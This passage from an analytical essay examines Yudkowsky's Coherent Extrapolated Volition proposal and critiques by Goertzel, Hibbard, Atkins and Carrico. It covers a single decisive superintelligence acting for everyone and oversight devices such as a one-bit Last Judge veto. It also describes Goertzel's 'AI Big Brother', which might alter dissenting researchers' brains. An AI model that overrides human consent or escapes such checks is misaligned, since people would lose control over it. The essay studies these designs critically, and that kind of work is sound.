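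People also disagree about what counts as an emergency. Someone who sees ageing as a disease would call the 150,000 daily deaths that Bostrom counted an emergency, but someone who accepts death at the end of a full life would disagree about most of them. Yudkowsky expected people's wishes to agree most where the need was most obvious, so treatment for people who want it would win agreement far more easily than treatment for people who don't.

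### The Last Judge

Before the programmers set the AI running permanently, they could look at the future it predicted. Yudkowsky worried that this would let the past veto the future. He therefore considered appointing a Last Judge, "chosen for their tolerance and broad-mindedness", who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single 1 or 0. He was not sure that the design would need a Last Judge. His general rule was to trust nothing until it visibly works better than you do, and he expected a finished theory of Friendly AI to determine which checks that rule required.

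He limited the judge to one bit because more would let the judge shape the result. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. Until the final start, the programmers could also vote to scrap the AI, since nobody was obliged to carry out a plan against their will.

The judge's task is harder than it sounds. If even a good future is bound to horrify people today, as Yudkowsky believed, horror is poor evidence that something has gone wrong:

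odds of a bad outcome after looking = odds before looking × P(horror if bad) / P(horror if good).

Suppose the judge starts with a 20% suspicion that the outcome is bad. If a bad outcome is certain to horrify him and a good one has a 95% chance of doing so, being horrified raises his suspicion only to about 21%, so he needs other evidence. Yudkowsky imagined the judge reading "the sage justifications in moral philosophy" for a world in which babies had left the path to becoming human and their parents wept. The judge would have to assess arguments from minds much cleverer than his own. Yudkowsky doubted that he could get ten such questions right.

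*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on LessWrong, describes the judge as someone who can intervene when the outcome has gone horribly wrong "beyond mere future shock". On Yudkowsky's scale, people at level four feel the least future shock, and the obvious place to find them in 2004 was the SL4 mailing list. Such a person could still oppose compulsory uploading, since someone can be unshocked by an idea without favouring it. But a search for someone broad-minded about the far future would tend to pass over people who dislike the idea of becoming posthuman. The choice of judge could therefore let the community's outlook back in, although only through a yes-or-no decision.

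In his restatement on Arbital, Yudkowsky replaced the abolitionists with ancient Greeks. If they build the AI and look at its output, they may reject the future because it has no glorious deaths in combat. If they virtuously refuse to look, an unnoticed mistake may turn their world into paperclips. He suggested putting a volunteer judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, meaning no, so that the programmers learn nothing more. This stops them from using what the judge saw to adjust the design, but it also gives the judge a strong personal reason to say yes.

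He added another check there, in case most of humankind turned out to be selfish. The AI would also extrapolate the project's contributors, weighted by their contributions, and let these extrapolated contributors vote on the result of extrapolating everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate without the parts of people that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. The contributors would then vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. They would have to judge only whether the outcome was too horrible to allow, not whether they preferred the alternative.

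If the Singularity Institute had built CEV, many of those contributors would have been transhumanists. They could not have ordered the AI to enhance anyone, but they could have stopped a future that banned enhancement if their extrapolated selves found it horrible enough. People who refused enhancement would have had no equivalent power to stop a future that required it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel thought a yes-or-no verdict was too crude. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation* (2005), he asked what a judge should do if very intelligent minds tend to settle into one of a few outlooks, and a person's surroundings largely determine which. The AI might choose the outlook that most people reach on average, and the judge could only accept this or reject everything. A judge who could divide the universe among the outlooks might give each a fair share and still produce something that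 none of them wanted.

Goertzel suggested a series of extrapolations instead:

1. The AI extrapolates humankind as it is.
2. Living people study the result.
3. The AI extrapolates humankind again, now that people have seen the first result.
4. They repeat this until successive results roughly agree for a few rounds.

This gives living people a part in the decision, which suits someone like Ruth much better than a judge who speaks for her. But she still can't refuse on her own behalf, and Yudkowsky believed that people would be harmed by reading their extrapolated selves' reasoning. Goertzel offered the idea mainly for amusement. He expected that humans would no longer control the future by the time anyone could build an accurate extrapolator.

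Cederborg argued in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that adding a judge does not make it less urgent to decide what the AI should aim at. He thought nobody could yet reliably tell a good aim from one that would be far worse than extinction if achieved. A judge may catch some bad aims, but someone has to know what to look for.

### The price of an argument

Yudkowsky set a charge of $10 to $1,000 for speculating on SL4, a rule that applied to the community rather than the machine. Earlier donations to the Singularity Institute counted towards the charge. Technical discussion and pointing out problems were free, but he promised to bill anyone who disguised speculation by adding "which could be a problem if".

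He thought people enjoy arguing about morality so much that they would do it instead of working on the technical questions. He compared this to planning the victory party before winning the battle. The charge also discouraged members from judging the procedure by whether it would deliver the future they already wanted. This was sensible, because the community was full of people with plans for the next million years.

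The rule was less helpful to critics of enhancement. A member who wrote that CEV might upload people by force would be both pointing out a problem and predicting an outcome, and Yudkowsky decided how to classify the message. Anyone who had already given the Institute $1,000 could speculate freely.

### Advice for al-Qaeda

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI. His short answer was that they would fail at the technical part and fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He worried more about brilliant, well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, who he thought were more likely to build one first and would also kill everyone.

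He then supposed that the terrorists could solve the technical part. They keep their aims, which include destroying Israel and the United States and subordinating women to men. But they are also cautious, and afraid of ruining the future of Islam through some mistake they can't see. The argument goes like this:

1. The terrorists imagine an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence, and ask what advice would stop him from ruining the future of Islam.
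2. One of them suggests telling him to study the Qur'an and carry out what it says. He would never take this advice, so it is useless.
3. They need advice general enough to correct deep mistakes that he doesn't know he is making. He might accept it if it is also what he would want them to do.
4. They advise him not to trust his present self, and to consult a version of himself who knew more, thought faster and had grown up further with other people.
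5. They would like him to consult only Muslims, but he won't, so they tell him to include the whole world.
6. They realise that they may be as wrong as he is, and follow their own advice.

Yudkowsky asked what he would tell the terrorists to do, and did that himself. To keep people from recommending themselves, he said he would delete their names from any advice they gave him. Someone called Dennis may think it fair that he should own the world, but nobody else has a reason to advise the programmers to listen to him.

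On Arbital, Yudkowsky made a similar point using the example of two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron by a factor of a million. Each would object if the other programmed his figure into an AI, and neither would be happy with a number in between. But they could agree to give the AI sound rules for learning from evidence and let it find the answer.

The argument is persuasive to builders who suspect they may be wrong, but it has much less force for someone who is sure. A terrorist can think that an unbeliever ought to doubt himself without seeing any reason to do the same. Yudkowsky left such people out by considering only projects whose builders were cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He admitted that he did not know whether even those builders would have anything left to fight over.

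The fifth step is also more about bargaining than finding mistakes. The terrorists include everyone because they can't get the American to include only Muslims. A bargain depends on what the parties disagree about, and Yudkowsky's two parties happen to agree on a lot. His terrorists dread losing a future in which Islam "spreads across stars and galaxies", so they share his hopes for space, though not his views on religion.

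### The same advice from opponents of enhancement

Suppose instead that the capable and cautious programmers oppose enhancement. They believe that growing old, dying and living in the body one was born with are part of a good human life. They ask what they would tell a transhumanist who was building the AI in their place.

Opponents of enhancement would get nowhere by telling the author to ban it. They could tell him to get his facts right, because they think he underestimates what people would lose, to think for longer, and to count everyone's wishes along with his own. They could take all of this advice themselves, and it would give them "knew more", much of "thought faster" and a say for all of humankind.

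The two teams might not agree to the extra neurons. An opponent of transhumanism could agree to consult a more powerful mind if he expected it to see that he was right, but not if he thought the added neurons would distort people's judgment. That would be like measuring the electron with an instrument he believes is broken. The transhumanist can answer that leaving out the neurons would stop both of them from finding their deepest mistakes. The argument from al-Qaeda can't settle this, because it supports only advice that both would give and take. For these two teams, it therefore supports a more modest formula than Yudkowsky's, with better information and more time but no added brainpower.

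Different groups would want the AI to extrapolate to different distances. The terrorists in Yudkowsky's example want a medium distance, because only a quarter of the world is Muslim and they hope the rest will convert. If most people now prefer an ordinary human life, opponents of enhancement would prefer a short distance, because they already have a majority. Transhumanists, like the terrorists, would want to go further in the hope that more people would come to agree with them. Yudkowsky was wary of extrapolating as far as possible. He could imagine handing the world to a volition he did not understand, but he wanted an understandable reason for doing so.

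Both teams could give each other some more obvious advice. The opponents would tell the transhumanist not to alter them against their will, and he would tell them not to stop him from altering himself. Many people on both sides could accept both rules, which together make up Sandberg's morphological freedom. Even the al-Qaeda programmers would presumably want the American to keep his machine from rewriting Muslims' minds.

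This is awkward for Yudkowsky, who told Rovner that the terrorists would sharply advise him against including a bill of rights. A right not to have one's mind rewritten seems to pass his own test, though the terrorists would certainly object to a list of his favourite rights. He could still raise the serious worry that the programmers might word it badly and that nobody could then remove it, but he could no longer dismiss the right as one side's attempt to take over. The right would not satisfy every opponent, since some think that other people's enhancement is itself the disaster.

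Someone who objects to extrapolation would want the AI to ask people what they want instead of calculating what better versions of them would say. Yudkowsky allowed for this only as a possible result of extrapolation. The AI would have to extrapolate everyone, including the objector, to discover that people did not want it to, and it would stop only if enough of them agreed. He could reply that doing exactly what people ask for gives Fred the empty box, because Fred wanted a diamond and was wrong about where it was. But a woman who wants no machine to model her mind is not making that kind of mistake, since she gets exactly what she asked for if the machine leaves her alone.

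The argument is weakest for people who object to superintelligence as such. They would tell al-Qaeda programmers who were building one to stop. Yudkowsky's thought experiment leaves this advice out because it begins with a team that has already decided to build. The team could still take the advice, since he insisted that programmers may always refuse. But he thought stopping would help nobody unless every careless project stopped as well, and he expected there to be many. If he was right, that was a reason to build a careful AI first. But this reason depends on his forecast, and someone who rejects the forecast will not find another reason in the thought experiment.

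Hibbard found this part of the essay confused and took it as a recommendation to ignore the politics of AI. He concluded that the Singularity Institute saw its own success as the only path to a safe outcome, and he doubted that it could beat Google, IBM or the American military.

### What remained

Yudkowsky kept most of his hopes out of the procedure, but several assumptions that an opponent of enhancement might dispute stayed in.

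| Commitment | Passage in the 2004 text | Place | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing and death should end | The "diametric opposite" of what he would prefer | Author's opinion | Opinion only |
| Humankind should fill the universe | "stars and galaxies become our cities" | Author's hope | Opinion only |
| Compulsory uploading might turn out to be right | "Maybe everyone will be uploaded whether they like it or not" | Author's example | Opinion only |
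| People should change slowly after the Singularity | "Take it sloooow" | Author's advice | Opinion only |
| The AI should make living people more intelligent | No such instruction | Procedure | Left out |
| Nobody may alter an adult who objects | "it will not be in the initial dynamic" | Procedure | Left out |
| More intelligent versions of people judge better | "more computing power, more neurons" | Procedure | Built in, for the models only |
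| Further thought improves moral views | "Encapsulate moral growth" | Procedure | Built in |
| One superintelligence acts first, for everyone | CEV as the first thing a Friendly AI carries out | Procedure | Built in |
| Everyone now alive counts, including refusers | "humanity's billions as they exist today" | Whose wishes count | Built in |
| A broad-minded person checks the result | The Last Judge | Safeguards | Built in, if the design needs a judge |

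The clearest example is Yudkowsky's opinion of ageing, which he gave in brackets while explaining what he meant by a background rule, in a passage about features that he then excluded. He still thought of ageing in this way four years later, when he imagined in *What I Think, If Not Why* a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it. He argued that nobody could call this a god that rules over us unless the fact that people age and die is a malevolent god. He added that he was barred from programming any of this into the AI.

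Hanson answered in the comments that even very abstract loves are loves, and that many people would see an AI built on Yudkowsky's loves as an act of war. Yudkowsky replied that someone who volunteers to share a pie equally may be acting on a personal value, but that this is quite different from taking the whole pie. His reply is fair about ageing and galaxies, but it works less well for the assumptions in the procedure, because someone can share a pie equally and still have chosen the kind of pie.

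The hope of filling the galaxies has no direct effect on the calculation either. Yudkowsky valued the trillions or octillions of people who might one day live there, and thought they might outweigh the six billion alive when he wrote, but he gave them no votes. They count only as far as living people's extrapolated selves care about them, so humankind could stay on Earth if it wanted to.

Yudkowsky thought that morality had improved greatly over a few thousand years, and he wanted the AI to look far enough ahead to find present customs that later people would regard as crimes, as people now regard slavery. His candidates included the caging of chimpanzees, school for children, ignorance of basic physics, and life without sandestins, the magical servants in Jack Vance's fantasy novels. He first gave this as a reason for living under CEV, but added that it also applied to the initial dynamic.

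On Arbital, Yudkowsky said explicitly that not every change is an improvement, and he counted a change as progress only if it came from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. A traditional believer's views could pass that test. In the 2004 essay he told anyone who thought the Pnakotic Manuscripts (invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft) were the source of all goodness that they were "covered", because the extrapolation would discover it. But a person who thinks that cleverness tends to lead people away from the truth would reject the test, and the AI has to treat that view as another opinion that further thought may confirm or remove.

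Yudkowsky mentioned compulsory uploading only in a list of possible shocks that also included legal rape and tentacle monsters. His opinion of it matters less than his decision to leave out a rule about consent. He moved too easily from the fact that good futures will shock us to the idea that a shocking future may be good. Slavery's defenders would have hated the America of 2000, but its victims would also have hated a future in which slavery had spread. Without a rule about consent, the procedure relies on extrapolated people to tell such cases apart.

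The single decisive AI is the clearest inheritance from the Singularitarians, and the plan still starts with one even if humankind later replaces it. People who would prefer several AIs, or none, get their wish only if the first AI finds that humankind agrees. Yudkowsky later wrote on Arbital that CEV was much too difficult for a first attempt. He advised builders to start with an AI that does one limited task and gets everyone out of immediate danger, and to save CEV for the second attempt. Even then, one project would act for everybody before anyone had consulted them.

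The choice of whose wishes count is close to neutral. All living people have a say, whatever they think of enhancement. In the Arbital version, Yudkowsky included young children, tribes that have never heard of AI, and any frozen people whom doctors could revive, since all of them would be present in the future. He left out the ordinary dead, remarking that the physicist Leo Szilard would not rise from the grave to complain. People who had paid to be frozen could therefore keep a say after legal death, unlike those who were buried. But there are only a few hundred frozen people among billions of living ones, so including them could hardly change the result.

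His advice to go slowly conflicts with all this. He told Rovner that he had become much more careful with his "Humanity points", which probably refers to role-playing games in which characters lose such points as they replace parts of their bodies with machinery. He had earlier promised endless growth for everyone, so the remark suggests that his own enthusiasm for enhancement had cooled. He did not write this advice into the procedure either, so extrapolated humankind could ignore it as freely as his views on ageing. The advice was also for people living after the Singularity, which he still wanted to reach before anyone less careful did.

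## Objections from inside the movement and from its critics

The ten questions at the end of Yudkowsky's 2004 essay are a fair sample of the concerns of people on his side. None of them is about CEV being too transhumanist. Rovner was worried about coercion. Samantha Atkins asked why people needed a machine to rescue them at all, and whether the wishes of a few exceptional people might be a better guide than everyone's. She had told Yudkowsky in 2001 that a Sysop coming to save everyone seemed too pat.

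### Atkins and the alien gift

Atkins agreed that it would be wonderful to stop humanity from destroying itself. But she wrote that Yudkowsky's machine, whatever he called it, would be an alien "gift" that fixed what people could not. Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself recursively, rewriting itself to become more intelligent and then using the extra intelligence to rewrite itself again. Atkins wanted people to do this, and asked, "Why not have humanity itself recursively self-improve?"

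Atkins had held a similar view for years. In September 2000 she told the Extropians that an intelligence built by linking humans together, and by automating how they find each other and share knowledge, would be more likely to empathise with humans. Yudkowsky replied that some of her ideas about empathy were "flat wrong" and came from growing up on a human planet, and she pointed out that he had grown up on one too.

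In 2004 Yudkowsky gave her two answers. The first was that CEV could be a temporary place to live that gave humanity "a breathing space to grow up". The second was that if a machine fixed people's problems, humanity would still have solved them, because the programmers and donors were human and had intended this. He said she could assign the moral responsibility to the Singularity Institute.

The second answer is too broad. If the intentions of a few dozen people make something humanity's own achievement, then a machine whose builders ignored everyone else's wishes would also be humanity's own achievement. Yudkowsky gave a better answer in the June message to Michael Roy Ames, where he called an AI's existence "transparent" if its decisions correctly approximate people's own. That makes the gift less alien, although living people would still not have done the growing up themselves.

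Neither answer explains why people shouldn't improve themselves instead. Yudkowsky probably thought enhanced humans would arrive too late to help. He wrote in the essay that growing computer power was making it steadily easier for careless teams to build a lethal AI, and he had argued in 1998 that surgical enhancement would take years and had to begin in infancy. Atkins could reject either forecast without objecting to anything in CEV.

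Her alternative, in which humanity improves itself, would have been harder on Ruth, the woman who refused the memory implant. It requires changing living people, and those who declined would fall behind, whereas CEV improves only its models of people.

Atkins also asked whether the most desirable volition might be rare, and whether one group's vision might be what most people would come to want once they were wise enough. She had a low opinion of the public, writing in a May 2003 SL4 message that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map and had read less than one non-fiction book since leaving school.

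Yudkowsky disliked the idea of giving wiser people more weight. He also argued that if the best people are not good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate them too, so it might as well extrapolate everyone. This argument works if everyone's extrapolated values are roughly the same. But he thought 80% of people might remain selfish however far the AI extrapolated them, in which case starting from the other 20% would produce a kinder result. His remaining objection was that no programmer is entitled to pick the 20%.

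Yudkowsky thought that if CEV turned out badly, the programmers might instead extrapolate an idealised generic human, or an imaginary civilisation of "genetically diverse individuals in the 99% niceness bracket". He meant these only as fallbacks, but the second would require somebody to define niceness, and he had told Atkins that programmers should not set such standards.

A questioner signing as XR7 asked whether Yudkowsky was pursuing CEV because he believed everyone else wanted what he wanted. He said no, and called CEV his attempt "not to be a jerk". He also said he would refuse to help people get certain things even if their idealised wishes agreed on them, and that a CEV could properly refuse too. He did not name these things or say how the AI would recognise them. Ruth would be safe if altering people by force were one of them, but Yudkowsky had told Rovner that he would not write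 in a rule of that kind.

The June exchange with Ames was about decision theory, and so was another member's concern. Mitchell Porter asked how an AI should choose between different mathematical ways of representing preferences. Members who objected on principle disliked being overruled, rescued or averaged in with everyone else. These are Extropian complaints, which suggests that members found CEV not Extropian enough. However, the evidence comes from only a few people, on a list that charged for speculation about outcomes.

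### Happiness, growth and choice

Three months before Yudkowsky posted his essay, another member of SL4 published a proposal that named its goals outright. Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, asked what values should guide the universe after technology had changed the nature of life and mind. He used Damien Broderick's word "transcension" for this change because, unlike the Singularity, it need not be fast. He arrived at his answer in three steps:

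1. Maximise happiness. This might produce a universe that consists of a single endless orgasm, with no minds or life in any familiar sense.
2. Maximise happiness and growth, where growth means an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. This rules out the constant orgasm, but humans are neither very happy nor very complex compared with what could replace them. Goertzel wrote that they were "basically begging to be transcended".
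3. Maximise happiness, growth and choice. Beings may then choose their own destiny, including unhappiness or stagnation.

He called the result Voluntary Joyous Growth. "Growth" is More's first principle in another form, and Goertzel put it directly into the AI's goals. Since nobody can maximise three things at once, the AI has to weigh them:

score = *w*₁ × happiness + *w*₂ × growth + *w*₃ × choice.

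Suppose giving Ruth the implant by force would add 2 units of happiness and 6 of growth, but take away 5 of choice. With equal weights of 1, the total is 2 + 6 − 5 = 3, so the AI gives her the implant. If choice counts double, the total is 2 + 6 − 10 = −2, so it doesn't. Goertzel did not set the weights. He said that choice was not an absolute commandment, and that when two beings' wills conflict, the AI should side with the one whose choice leads to more happiness and growth overall.

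Goertzel did consider a version that puts choice first and uses happiness and growth only to settle conflicts. Ruth would be much safer under that version. He preferred the more flexible formula because, with choice first, people might retire to private video games and refuse to grow for all eternity.

CEV does not include growth as a goal. The AI would pursue growth or stillness only if people's extrapolated wishes called for it. A man who shared Yudkowsky's friends and many of his hopes did include growth, so leaving it out was a real decision and not something everyone on SL4 took for granted.

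Goertzel was also open about which human beliefs he would exclude. Yudkowsky was already saying that an AI should be "humane", meaning that it should embody what people wish they were. Goertzel replied that most people wish to be believers in God. He thought this belief ethically undesirable and felt responsible for keeping it out of any AI that would outlast humanity, though he conceded that this might sound "bizarrely egomaniacal". Yudkowsky's essay gives an atheist programmer no such right. The condition that people "knew more" would remove belief in God from the models only if that belief were mistaken.

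Goertzel considered getting around the problem by asking what humans would wish they were if they were wiser, an idea very close to CEV. He rejected it because defining "wiser" requires a standard beyond what humans are or wish to be. Yudkowsky's later procedure at least partly answers this objection, because the AI starts from people's own present idea of wisdom and repeatedly refines it. Yudkowsky had commented on a draft of Goertzel's essay, but there is no sign that he took the idea from it.

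Goertzel's technical argument for short, abstract goals was that an AI that rewrites itself many times will probably lose anything as messy as humaneness, whereas a simple principle might survive. He called this an intuition and wanted to test it on primitive self-modifying programs. Even if he was right, a goal's survival wouldn't show that the goal is good, since he expected a lust for power to survive just as well for the same reason.

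Goertzel wanted to keep a place on Earth for people who would rather live as they do now, partly because he valued choice and partly for political reasons. He argued that builders should prefer a future they find slightly less attractive if far more people will accept it, because they have a better chance of achieving it. Sandberg had defended the right to refuse enhancement on similar grounds. But Goertzel doubted that anyone could guarantee such a place after a transcension. Rather than lie about the guarantee or go ahead against people's will, he chose to persuade them that the risk was worth taking.

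Goertzel also described a more cautious course called "AI Big Brother". People would build an AI only somewhat smarter than themselves to keep human life roughly as it is, improve health and food supplies, and stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. It would allow a transcension only if the vast majority of living humans agreed. It might also have to alter the brains of rebellious AI researchers. This plan protects people who reject transcension more than CEV does, because it requires actual consent, but it treats dissenting scientists far worse. Goertzel found it unappealing but conceded that it might be the best option.

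### Counting wishes as they are

Goertzel kept returning to Yudkowsky's idea, and in 2005 he proposed a variant in which living people would study each extrapolation before the AI made the next one. In the same message he proposed a second series of extrapolations that began with "human race plus AI's", so that machines would also contribute to the volition. Yudkowsky's initial procedure includes only humans and lets them decide whether to admit anyone else.

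In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), Goertzel objected to extrapolation itself. He rewrote the story of Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred, so that Fred instead wants to marry Susie because she is smart and sexy. The AI looks into Fred's mind, finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, predicts that a more spiritual Fred would be disgusted, and concludes that marrying her is not part of his volition. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of any being that did this to him and then told him what he "really" wanted.

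The rewritten story works because it keeps the procedure the same and changes only the reader's sympathies. Most people are glad to see a murder called off, so they don't look closely at the method. Yudkowsky could reply that Fred's wish to be free of lust counts only if it is his own and grows stronger as he learns more, and that a volition need not lead to any interference. But Goertzel also thought that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way. An AI that works this out and arranges his world accordingly takes that discovery away from him, even if it is correct.

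His alternative uses "volition" in the ordinary sense, for what a person chooses. He called a set of goals together with the beliefs they depend on a "gobs". The AI takes everyone's gobs and searches for a single one that scores well on four measures:

- logical consistency
- compactness, meaning how briefly it can be stated
- average similarity to the sets that people actually hold
- the evidence for its beliefs.

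He preferred one search to a series of improvements because of his experiments with a reasoning program. When he started with inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time, he sometimes ended up very far from where he began, even though a consistent set existed close by. He admitted that this was not quite the same as CEV. The result is still a useful warning about any method that improves a person in stages, since each stage can look reasonable while the total change is enormous.

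Goertzel admitted that his method has many settings for people to argue over, among them the kind of average. The effect of that setting can be large. Suppose that a scale runs from 0, no enhancement, to 10, enhancement for everyone, and that ninety people are at 0 and ten are at 10. Ignore the other three measures, and let the AI choose the point *g* that minimises the sum of

|*g* − *x*|ᵖ

over all the people's positions *x*. With *p* = 1 it chooses 0, the majority's view. With *p* = 2 it chooses 1, the ordinary mean. As *p* grows very large, the answer approaches 5, halfway between the two groups, however few people are at 10. Goertzel suspected that CEV would turn out to have just as many settings if anyone wrote it down as precisely, and he was probably right.

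| | Voluntary Joyous Growth | CEV | Coherent Aggregated Volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the AI's aims come from | Three goals the builders choose | People's idealised wishes | People's present goals and beliefs |
| Place of growth | A goal in itself | Only if idealised people want it | As far as people want it now |
| Ruth's refusal | One consideration among three | The starting point, which may change | Counts as it stands, as one among billions |

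The last method counts Ruth's refusal as she states it but gives her no veto. If most people now think that everyone should have the implant, the average will reflect this. A commenter on *A review of proposals toward safe AI* complained that the method would also include people's wishes for the death of rival groups unmodified "and thereby destroys the world". That overstates the case, because averaging dilutes a hatred that few people share and makes opposite hatreds offset each other. But a widespread hatred of a small group would survive, whereas CEV would at least take into account whether those who feel it wish they didn't. Goertzel conceded that his method would probably inherit more of humanity's bad side, and considered restricting it to goals people hold in a reflective mood.

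### Hibbard and the missing vote

Bill Hibbard's main complaint was that the Singularity Institute had no place for democratic politics. In May 2003, his *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (Hibbard, 2003) argued that whoever owned the largest AIs would choose their values. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. The researchers' good intentions would matter little, because wealthy organisations would buy, copy or seize their ideas. In his view, only a broad public movement and a government agency with powers of enforcement could make the owners protect everyone. He correctly predicted that the most powerful AIs would run on five-billion-dollar computers and not on the machines on researchers' desks.

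Hibbard also saw "contempt for the democratic process" in the Institute's circle, citing messages by Atkins and Yudkowsky, and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s. The quotations support him. Atkins's remarks about demons and maps come from a reply in this debate, and Yudkowsky wrote that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows" and that democracy had known bugs that would kill people in a Singularity.

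Yudkowsky had taken this position well before the argument with Hibbard. In September 2000 Atkins quoted him on the Extropians list as saying that one group would create one mind, and that mind would create the Singularity. "At some point, you just have to trust someone," Yudkowsky wrote. He granted that voting and laws make sense in ordinary social life, where situations recur, but thought this situation would happen only once. In a later essay for the website Cato Unbound, *Is That Your True Rejection?*, he traced his "small-l libertarian tendencies" to the long record of government incompetence, indifference and malevolence.

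CEV addresses half of Hibbard's complaint. It gives everyone a share in deciding what the AI does, which is more than any government or company had offered. But it gives nobody outside the project a say in whether to build the AI or how to define "volition". Yudkowsky had joked on the Foresight Institute site about taking silence for consent, and CEV contains no better way to obtain consent beforehand. This affects opponents of enhancement more than most people. As voters they could stop or change the project in advance, while under CEV they have to hope that their extrapolated selves win the argument afterwards. Democratic control has risks for them too, since a majority of voters can make a treatment compulsory.

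In December 2005, Hibbard called CEV an improvement on the earlier theory because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "mistaken". He still thought the politics were hopeless. Even if the Institute built the AI first, he expected the American government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they continued. He cited the precedent of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who had been treated this way after applying for a patent on an encryption device in 1977.

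Hibbard's technical objections vary in quality. He asked what would guide the AI while it was still learning enough to work out anyone's volition. This is a good question, and Yudkowsky's essay doesn't answer it because he deliberately left out the technical side. Hibbard also noticed that Yudkowsky mocked AIs that would mistake tiny smiley faces for happy humans, yet relied on his own AI to recognise when people would scream. But the two cases differ, because Yudkowsky worried that training might give an AI the wrong goal, and such an AI can still understand what a face is.

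Hibbard's mathematical objection was weaker. Yudkowsky hoped to prove that an AI's goal would stay the same as it rewrote itself. Hibbard objected by citing Gödel's theorem, under which any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. But a statement about one program's goal need not be among them, so the proof Yudkowsky wanted may well exist.

Hibbard also objected that CEV computes a "final" volition, although history has no final state. This is partly a misreading, because Yudkowsky's procedure can replace itself. Hibbard instead proposed a superintelligence that would keep interacting with people and learning from their happiness and unhappiness. This contrast between continuing contact and a calculation made in advance is close to what Goertzel later said about Fred. Neither man's objection depends on hostility to enhancement.

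### Where the idea came from

Other critics base their objections on the proposal's origins, and an early version of this kind of objection came from inside the movement. In June 2002 Eugen Leitl told Yudkowsky that if he made an AI it was "most assuredly yours". Yudkowsky replied that whoever builds an AI need not leave "a personal stamp" on it, since any other competent group might have built an identical machine.

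That reply contains a usable test of whether a trace of the author's background matters. It matters if another competent team with different beliefs would have written the clause differently and the difference would change the outcome. "Knew more" passes fairly easily, since nearly everyone wants to correct plain mistakes. The extra neurons fail, because a team that distrusted enhancement would have left them out. Two years later Yudkowsky conceded that programmers' choices would make "huge differences", so he no longer claimed that the trace could vanish completely.

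Critics often confuse the claim that a proposal is suspect because transhumanists thought of it with the claim that a particular clause favours what transhumanists want. This test separates the two. The proposal's origin is a reason to read it carefully, and perhaps a reason not to trust the builders, but a sound procedure can come from anyone. A clause that favours what transhumanists want would be a defect no matter who wrote it.

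Dale Carrico, a critic of transhumanism who wrote the blog Amor Mundi, argued in *A Superlative Schema* (2007) that transhumanists had taken over the attributes of God and given them technical names. Omniscience became superintelligence, omnipotence became enhanced powers and very long lives, and perfect benevolence became superabundance. He thought a fear of human limits drove this, and answered that "we will never transcend our need of one another".

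Carrico does not mention CEV or Friendly AI in the post, and his scheme fits them only loosely, because it matches God's goodness with material plenty, not a benevolent machine. Yudkowsky had anticipated the comparison. He thought one advantage of CEV was that humanity would never hand its destiny to "an external god", and wrote that imaginary gods give orders and demand allegiance, whereas a real CEV would "shut up and help". But in the same passage about destiny he kept "Applied Theology" as a fallback if extrapolation failed, so Carrico's suspicion was not far-fetched.

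Carrico's political argument bears on CEV more directly. In the comments under the post, he wrote that ideology starts from the fact that people want different things and then becomes a dream of merging them into "a singular vision". He saw politics as a way for people with incompatible aims to go on sharing a world. CEV does not have to merge everything, since it acts only where wishes agree, and Yudkowsky wanted it to leave options open where people's future decisions are unpredictable. But the AI reconciles people's wishes by calculation, without the people ever meeting. In another post that month, *Democracy at the Transhumapalooza* (2007), Carrico wrote that "technocratic elitism" suited those who wanted to assure the powerful that ordinary people knew too little to have a say. This describes Atkins's 2003 message better than CEV, which counts the least informed voter as much as the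 programmer.

Carrico supported experimental medicine for people who freely consent to it, and the variety of ways of life that would result, so he did not oppose enhancement as such. By his standard, both Ruth's refusal and her neighbour's implant are acceptable, which is also what Sandberg wanted. Carrico would presumably not accept a modelled Ruth's consent in place of the real Ruth's.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the best-known recent criticism based on the movement's origins. By 2023 they were using the name TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism and longtermism. In their 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", they argued that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and that their ideals drive the race to build general AI. Adam Becker attacked many of the same hopes, including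 immortality and the settlement of space, in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*. These arguments concern why people want to build such machines and the harm the pursuit does to others, and do not depend on how an AI would idealise anybody's wishes.

To extend the eugenics charge to CEV, a critic would need to show that it ranks people by quality. The main procedure does not, since it counts everyone alive and Yudkowsky refused to give extra weight to the wise. The closest match is the fallback civilisation made up of people from the top bracket for niceness. Those people would be imaginary, and the programmers would turn to them only after a failure. Still, Yudkowsky does consider selecting better humans to decide the future, and an objection to that passage would not depend on one's view of the Extropians.

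### What Yudkowsky said later

Yudkowsky remained a transhumanist after 2004. In a 2007 essay, "Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism", he argued that transhumanism just applies ordinary humane values without exceptions. Nearly everyone thinks it is good to save a young person's life or to protect a child from a disease that lowers intelligence. Transhumanists think it is also good to save a very old person's life and to raise intelligence that is already normal. On this view, people who accept the ordinary cases and reject the others have to explain where the value stops applying.

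This argument is a strong reply to anyone who thinks death is bad at forty and good at a hundred merely because a hundred is the usual limit. It is much weaker against Ruth, who can agree that memory is good for those who want more of it and isn't asking for an exception based on age or on what is normal. The argument is also about what people should want, while CEV is meant to work whatever they decide. Yudkowsky kept the argument separate from CEV in his later Arbital account, where he still did not make enhancement one of the AI's goals.

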